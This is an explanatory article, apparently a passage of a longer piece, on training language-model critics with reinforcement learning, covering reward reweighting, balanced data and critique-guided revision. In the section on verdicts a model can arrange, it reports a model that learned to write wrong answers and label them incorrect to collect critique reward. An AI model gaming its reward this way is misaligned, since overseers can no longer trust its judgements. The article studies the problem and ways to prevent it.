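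If 90% of the answers are correct, a critic that labels every answer "correct" scores 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 on average, while a perfect critic scores only 0.70. A critic that correctly classifies 85% of the correct answers and 85% of the wrong ones scores about 0.60, less than the critic that labels every answer "correct".

Yang and colleagues also tried a reweighted reward that removes this advantage. If m is the average share of correct answers, the reward for a right verdict is 0.35/m when the answer is correct and 0.35/(1 − m) when it is wrong. With m = 0.9, the reward is 0.39 for accepting a correct answer and 3.5 for rejecting a wrong one.

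| Critic, when 90% of answers are correct | Average under the plain reward | Average under the reweighted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always says "correct" | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Always says "incorrect" | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| Recognises 85% of each kind | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Perfect | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The reweighting changes when a critic should accept an answer. Under the plain reward, it should accept any answer that is more likely right than wrong. Under the reweighted reward, it should accept only answers whose chance of being right is above m, here 90%, so it should reject any answer that looks less reliable than average.

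That makes the critic better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, but not necessarily more accurate on easy tasks. If the 85% critic judges 1,000 answers, it rejects 85 of the 100 wrong ones and 135 of the 900 correct ones, so about three in five of its rejections are mistakes. Its accuracy is 85%, compared with 90% for the critic that accepts everything. Whether the extra rejections are worth it depends on how much harm a missed error does.

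Smaller changes to the reward had the expected effect. When Yang and colleagues gave the critic a reward of 0.8 for rejecting a wrong answer and 0.6 for accepting a correct one, it accepted fewer correct answers, but a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. Swapping the two rewards had the opposite effect.

In GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight if a group contains only critiques of one answer, because every right verdict in the group earns the same amount. Yang and colleagues avoided complete cancellation by computing advantages over answers and critiques together. A critic that always says "correct" also learns nothing from a group of critiques of one wrong answer, since all of them earn 0.

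The weights become extreme as the policy improves. At m = 0.99, the critic gets 99 times as much reward for rejecting a wrong answer as for accepting a correct one. This makes checker errors especially dangerous. At such a pass rate, half of the answers marked wrong can actually be correct, and the critic would get its largest rewards for rejecting them.

### Reweighting compared with balanced data

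A trainer can change which answers the critic sees instead of changing the reward. Yang and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and excluded the question from critique training if the answers were all correct or all wrong. For each remaining question, they kept one correct and one wrong answer, chosen at random. They compared this 1:1 filter with random sampling on Qwen2.5-7B, with and without the reweighted reward.

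| How the critic's training answers were chosen | Critique accuracy | Accuracy of the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 74.9% | 57.3% |
| At random, with reweighted rewards | 77.4% | 58.0% |
| 1:1 filter | 78.6% | 59.3% |

The critique test contained equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, so a critic that always gave the same verdict would score 50%. Even the critic trained on random answers scored far above that. The imbalance lowered its score by about four points, and reweighting recovered most of them. The differences in the last column are less certain, since one of AMC23's 40 problems accounts for half a point of the filter's two-point lead over random sampling.

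Wrong answers were in the majority in this experiment. Only about 10% of the answers were correct early in training and about 45% late in training, so the unbalanced data favoured a critic that says "incorrect". Yang and colleagues assume that over a few steps a critic can only trade accuracy on one kind of answer for accuracy on the other. If it gains δ on correct answers and loses δ on wrong ones, its average reward changes by

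0.7 × (2m − 1) × δ

At m = 0.1 this is −0.56δ, and at m = 0.9 it is +0.56δ. By this formula, the pull towards "incorrect" early in the run was as strong as the pull towards "correct" would be on a task with 90% correct answers. The experiment didn't test tasks where most answers are correct.

The filter would also run short of data there. With five answers per question, 41% of questions have at least one right and one wrong answer at a pass rate of 0.9, but only 5% do at 0.99. Reweighting can use every answer, but it can't produce more wrong ones.

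The model trained only to answer questions averaged 56.7%, so even adding critiques of randomly chosen answers came with a small improvement. Joint training also used more computing time. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method converges more slowly than ordinary training, and they compared models trained on the same questions but not with the same amount of computation.

### Verdicts that a model can arrange or guess

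A model that critiques its own answers can write answers that are easy to judge. When Yang and colleagues rewarded only the critiques and let the model supply the answers, the model learned to write wrong answers and label them all incorrect. Using a fixed set of prepared answers prevented this. Rewarding correct answers along with the critiques also prevented it, and in that setting newly generated answers worked better than prepared ones.

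On an easy task, a model can reach a similar state without cheating. It answers nearly everything correctly, labels nearly every answer "correct", and rightly receives nearly all of the reward. Its critiques may still be useless on the few answers it gets wrong.

A right verdict is also weak evidence of a good critique, because random guessing gets half the verdicts right on balanced data. Yang and colleagues therefore added a reward for critiques that lead to a correct revision. The model revises its answer after each critique, and a successful revision adds 0.7 to the critique's reward if the verdict was "incorrect" or 0.1 if it was "correct". With one revision per critique, this improved both critiques and answers.

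On easy tasks, the added reward can replace a critic's bias towards acceptance with one towards rejection, unless the policy often spoils correct answers after false alarms. Suppose 90% of answers are correct and the policy always produces a correct revision when a critique reports a mistake. Accepting a correct answer earns 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8, and wrongly rejecting it still earns 0.7 because the revised answer is correct. A critic that labels every answer incorrect would then average 0.77, while one that labels every answer correct would average about 0.72. A perfect critic would still earn the most, at 0.86.

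The imbalance is even larger for critics that check individual steps, since a wrong solution often contains many correct steps. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TIM-PRM*, trained a critic to check each step of a solution to a maths problem with an image. The critic can query another tool about the image before labelling a step. Most of the labels in its training data were "correct", so the researchers gave extra weight to examples with at least one incorrect step, to keep the critic from accepting everything.

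On a test that counts performance on correct and incorrect steps equally, the eight-billion-parameter critic scored 61.7, against 61.1 for the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B. The two-billion-parameter critic led a general model of its size by more, 60.3 to 51.1. Both critics differ from an ordinary critic in their tool as well as their weighting, so these scores can't show how much the weighting contributed.

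### Finding mistakes on an easy test

Mostly correct answers were already proving hard to judge in 2024. In *Critic-CoT*, Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct to check a solution step by step and rewrite it from the first mistake onwards. They trained separate versions for GSM8K and the harder MATH problems.

| Measure | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that were correct | 91.7% | 57.6% |
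| Overall accuracy of the critic's verdicts | 92.3% | 72.2% |
| Share of wrong answers the critic caught | 58.2% | 73.7% |
| Share of rejected answers that were really wrong | 53.3% | 66.1% |

The critic's accuracy on GSM8K answers was 92.3%, only 0.6 percentage points higher than accepting every answer would have given. About 110 of the 1,319 answers were wrong. The critic caught 64 of them and also rejected 56 correct answers.

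False alarms are a problem mostly because errors are scarce. The GSM8K critic rejected fewer than 5% of correct answers, whereas the MATH critic rejected roughly 30%. If the GSM8K critic had kept the same error rates on a set with as many wrong answers as MATH-500, about 90% of its rejections would have been justified. But scarcity doesn't explain why it caught a smaller share of the wrong answers than the MATH critic did. The mistakes that remain on easy problems may be harder to spot, or the critic may have learned to accept answers too readily.

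A critic can be nearly useless even when its overall accuracy is high. Zheng and colleagues trained one version only to revise answers. On GSM8K, 90.8% of its verdicts were right, but it caught only 11.4% of the wrong answers.

The full GSM8K critic still raised accuracy from 91.7% to 93.3%, or about 21 more problems, when the model revised its answers until the critic found no further mistakes. On MATH-500, the same procedure added only 0.2 points, even though the critic caught a larger share of the errors. A critic's value therefore depends on what the policy does with its verdicts. On easy problems, the policy may be able to fix a real mistake and also return to the right answer after a false alarm.

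In the second stage of training, Zheng and colleagues sampled equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions per question. This alone didn't solve the problem, because the critiques of wrong solutions were less reliable. In a manual check of the GSM8K training data, all the sampled critiques of correct solutions were sound, compared with 86% of those for wrong ones. For revision training, the researchers left out comments on the correct steps before a mistake because they doubted that explaining why those steps were right would help.

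### How many good answers to include

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, varied the balance directly. Their method, SCRIT, trains Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on its own critiques. The model can see a correct reference solution while it writes these critiques. It then checks whether its proposed correction is right, and only critiques that pass are used for training. After training, the model can critique solutions without a reference.

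The table compares three mixtures, each with 10,000 training examples. Correction accuracy is the share of problems on which the critic's corrected solution was right. The error-finding score combines the critic's accuracy on correct solutions with its accuracy at locating the first mistake in wrong ones.

| Correct and wrong solutions in the training data | Correction accuracy | Error-finding score |
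|---|---|---|
| 75% correct, 25% wrong | 55.1% | 38.1 |
| 50% of each | 56.8% | 40.2 |
| 25% correct, 75% wrong | 56.6% | 41.0 |

Training mostly on correct solutions produced the worst critic, both for corrections and for finding errors. Training mostly on wrong solutions scored 1.5 points higher for corrections and 2.9 points higher for finding errors. That was about as good as training on the balanced mixture, slightly better on one measure and slightly worse on the other. A critic seems to need plenty of mistakes to learn from, but these results are no reason to remove the correct solutions.

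Correct answers may be more useful for teaching a model to solve problems than for teaching it to criticise solutions. In *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) have a student model answer a question, then have a larger teacher model critique the answer and write an improved one. The student learns to produce the improved answer from the question, its own attempt and the critique. After training, it receives only the question.

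The critique can describe an answer's merits as well as its flaws, so correct attempts can also serve as training examples. The student imitates text written by a stronger model, so it could learn from a clearer or more complete solution even if its own answer was right. An optimiser that compares only pass/fail marks would learn nothing from the same pair, because both answers pass. Critiques of successes may teach more when the student has a better answer to imitate.

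Training a model to use critiques may be safer than training it to write them. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues found that training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write critiques lowered its score on the instruction-following test IFEval from 76.9% to 55.6%. The model trained with Critique-Guided Distillation, which teaches it to use critiques, avoided this loss and averaged 5.4 points higher on five maths benchmarks than the model trained to write them.

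### Inserted errors and borrowed ones

A policy that rarely fails gives its critic few mistakes to learn from, so someone has to supply them. OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a code critic introduced in 2024, partly on bugs that people had inserted into programs, so the trainers knew what it should find. Zheng and colleagues note that CriticGPT was meant to help human reviewers, so finding more of the bugs mattered more than avoiding false alarms.

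Having a model insert the errors is cheaper, but it worked badly in experiments by Tang and colleagues, who compared three ways of producing training critiques from the same problems and solutions. With 170,000 examples, the critic trained on critiques written with reference solutions reached a correction accuracy of 58.3%, and the one trained on ordinary critiques, written without a reference, reached 55.1%. The critic trained on inserted errors got worse as the data grew and ended at 49.0%, below the model's 53.0% before this training.

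The inserted errors were too simple and too alike. Most were arithmetic slips or confused variables, so a critic could learn to look for those and miss the more varied mistakes in real solutions. *Save Your Saturated Data* had more success with wrong solutions that the policy wrote on request, but the policy learned to avoid those solutions rather than diagnose their errors.

Tang and colleagues took their real mistakes from seven other models, some with only 1.5 billion parameters, and kept only problems with at least one correct and one wrong solution. The choice of model hardly mattered. Using solutions from just one of the seven lowered correction accuracy by 0.3 to 0.9 points, and solutions from the smallest models gave slightly better error-finding scores than the full mixture. Weaker models could therefore supply real mistakes on problems that a strong policy always solves.

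Easy problems even had an advantage for training critics. Critics trained on problems where the seven models gave fewer different answers scored 42.3 at finding errors, compared with 38.1 for critics trained on problems with more different answers. The self-check may partly explain this, since 91.8% of the critiques passed it on GSM8K but only 27.1% did on olympiad problems. An easy problem with a known wrong solution can be useful for training a critic, even if the policy has nothing more to learn from answering it.

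The improved critic still helped little with the model's own solutions. When Tang and colleagues gave it deliberately incorrect solutions, training raised correction accuracy from 39.7% to 50.0%. On solutions by the original Qwen model, accuracy rose only from 61.7% to 62.9%. On GSM8K, where nearly all of that model's solutions were correct, accuracy was 96.7% before and after training.

### When every revision succeeds

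Critiques can also train the policy itself, by helping it turn failures into successes. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen et al., 2026) gives an example in which the policy must maximize the sum of the cubes of 1,970 positive integers that add up to 2,007. The policy correctly chose one 38 and 1,969 ones, but it added 54,872 and 1,969 incorrectly. A judge model's critique pointed out the error and stated the correct total, 56,841, which the policy gave on its second attempt. Since the critique contained the answer, a successful revision doesn't always show that the policy could have found the answer from a hint.

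In use, the policy usually has to answer without a critique, but ordinary reinforcement learning over both attempts mostly taught it to use critiques. On Knights and Knaves, a puzzle about who is telling the truth, it reached 63.6% on the second attempt but only 35.2% on the first. When trained on single attempts, it did slightly better, at 37.3%.

Song and colleagues therefore trained the policy to produce the revised answer directly from the original question. As the baseline, they subtracted the average reward of the first attempts. If they had subtracted the average reward of the revisions instead, critiques good enough to make every revision succeed would have made every reward equal the baseline. The update would then have been zero, even if the first attempts often failed.

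Suppose five of eight first attempts are correct, and all eight revisions are correct after critiques. If the baseline is the average reward of the revisions, each revision's reward minus the baseline is 1 − 1 = 0, but if the baseline is the average reward of the first attempts, the difference is 1 − 0.625 = 0.375.

| First attempts correct | Revisions correct | Advantage of a correct revision, baseline from revisions | Advantage of a correct revision, baseline from first attempts |
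|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 | 0.375 |
| 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

Song and colleagues by default end an episode if the first attempt is correct, so only the three failures in this example would lead to revisions. If all three revisions succeed, their advantages are still 0 under one baseline and 0.375 under the other.

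The first-attempt baseline preserves the signal only on problems that the policy solves easily with a critique but still sometimes fails without one. Once the first attempts are all correct, this baseline also gives successful revisions an advantage of 0.

In the experiments with artificial zeros, the answers came from the policy itself, so most of the pushes cancelled. Here the revisions come from a different distribution, that of the policy when given a critique. Raising their probability moves the unaided policy towards what it can do with a critique, so the pushes needn't cancel. In effect, the policy imitates its own critique-guided revisions with a weight of 0.375.

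This benefit depends on leaving out a standard correction. In theory, a trainer should multiply each revision's update by the ratio between its probability without the critique and its probability with it. Song and colleagues prove that with this correction, both baselines give the same average update, apart from the factor of 7/8 for groups of eight. But the ratios were unusable. For whole answers to AIME 2024 problems, their average logarithm was 142, which corresponds to a factor of more than 10^61. Training was more stable without the correction, and the choice of baseline then affects the average update as well as the noise.

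Another option is to compare each revision with the attempt it replaced. In the example with eight revisions, the three that repaired a failure would get an advantage of 1 and the other five would get 0. The average is again 0.375, but the advantages vary more. Song and colleagues also wanted the model to keep learning from revisions of correct answers, since these can be cleaner solutions.

On both Knights and Knaves and competition maths, the first-attempt baseline led to clearly higher accuracy than the revision baseline, for first and second attempts. Imitating the correct revisions, with no baseline, did worse than using either baseline. Imitation ignores failed revisions, so its lower accuracy suggests that they were useful for training even when a written critique was available.

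Trained with the first-attempt baseline, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 80.2% of the Knights and Knaves puzzles on its first attempt, compared with 37.3% after single-attempt training. On MATH-500 the gain was much smaller, from 52.6% to 54.8%. The untrained model had scored 5.8% and 37.6% on these tests, respectively, so the experiments mainly concern tasks that were hard for the model before training.

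When Song and colleagues replaced the critiques with a sentence that said only whether the previous answer was correct, the self-distillation method worked less well on both tasks. A critique can therefore teach a model more than the verdict alone, at least when there is a mistake to explain.

A second method trains the policy to predict the critique itself. This does not require answers to differ in reward, so in principle it could provide a signal even when every answer is correct. But if the critiques of correct answers are all much alike, the policy will soon predict them almost perfectly, and little signal will remain. The method reached 88.0% on Knights and Knaves and 56.7% on MATH-500.

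### Pairing revisions with earlier failures

When all revisions are correct, *MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares them with the failures that came before. The policy first writes eight answers to a problem. If some are correct and some are wrong, GRPO trains on them as usual. If all eight are correct, the trainer makes no update. If all eight are wrong, another model describes the main mistake and suggests how to fix it, and the policy tries eight more times, with at most two such rounds.

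The new attempts may again be a mixture, in which case GRPO can use them. If they are all correct, GRPO would give each an advantage of 0. MulFeRL instead pairs each success with a randomly chosen failure from the previous round and minimises

−log σ(τ × [s(success) − s(failure) − γ])

Here s is an answer's average log-probability per token, relative to a fixed reference model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant τ controls how sharply the loss responds to the gap between the two scores, and γ sets an optional margin by which the success's score should exceed the failure's. Minimising the loss raises the success's score and lowers the failure's.

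The two answers have different prompts, since the success followed written feedback and the first-round failure didn't. The loss therefore makes the success more probable when the prompt includes the feedback, and the failure less probable when it doesn't. Any improvement in unaided success has to carry over from the prompt with feedback to the one without it. Song and colleagues' method targets unaided success more directly because it trains the policy to write the revised answer from the original question.

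Li and colleagues measured the effect of the pairing by removing it from the training of Qwen2.5-7B-Base.

| Training method | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Full MulFeRL | 24.00% | 78.72% |
| Without pairing revisions and failures | 19.67% | 76.12% |
| Without any feedback or revisions (GRPO) | 16.00% | 70.84% |

The pairing accounts for about a third of the gain over GRPO on MATH-500, and new attempts with feedback provide the rest. The pairing appears to matter more on AIME, but that test has only 30 problems, so the difference is uncertain even when averaged over five runs. The policy can evidently learn from revisions that are all correct, provided training takes into account that it failed without help.

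Some of the improvement could come from GPT-4o, the stronger model that wrote the feedback. With GPT-4o, the average over eight benchmarks was 68.4%, compared with 61.2% for GRPO. When the feedback came instead from a frozen copy of the original Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the model being trained, the average was 65.6%. Much of the gain therefore didn't require a stronger critic, though it did require more computation, since every failed group led to further attempts.

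The same comparison raises doubts about how widely the critique-prediction method helps. In tests by Li and colleagues, the method averaged 62.8% on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a little above GRPO, but 39.1% on Qwen2.5-7B-Base, slightly below GRPO's 39.6%. Its large gains on logic puzzles may not be typical of general maths training.

MulFeRL uses no feedback on problems that the policy solves at once, and it uses feedback less often as the policy improves. Li and colleagues designed it that way because they think feedback is most needed when the policy fails. Their results support that choice for hard problems, but they didn't test feedback on correct answers.

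### Preferred and rejected answers that grow alike

A model can also judge its own answers. In a self-rewarding loop, it writes several answers to a prompt, grades them, and learns to prefer the best to the worst. The improved model then writes and grades the next set. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) finds that the rejected answers improve along with the preferred ones, which weakens the loop because the two become more and more alike.

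The usual preference-training loss moves the model in the direction

∇log π(preferred) − ∇log π(rejected)

where π is the probability the model gives to an answer. If the two answers are nearly the same text, the two terms nearly cancel and the model learns little. If they are different texts of equal quality, the terms don't cancel, but the update then follows whatever difference the judge happened to favour. GRPO makes no update when all the grades are equal. A method that always picks a winner and a loser can keep changing the model after the useful differences have gone.

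*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* pairs answers from different stages of training. The original model supplies the rejected answers, and a later version helps supply the preferred ones. This keeps a gap in quality between the two even when the current model's answers are all about equally good. MulFeRL also contrasts two groups of answers, but both come from the same policy, one with feedback and one without.

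An old answer may not show much about what the current model still gets wrong. It may differ from current answers mainly in length or style, and the model may no longer be likely to write anything like it, so making it less likely changes little. Failure prefixes went out of date in a similar way. As the model improves, trainers who use old answers for contrast may need to replace them with answers closer to what it writes now.
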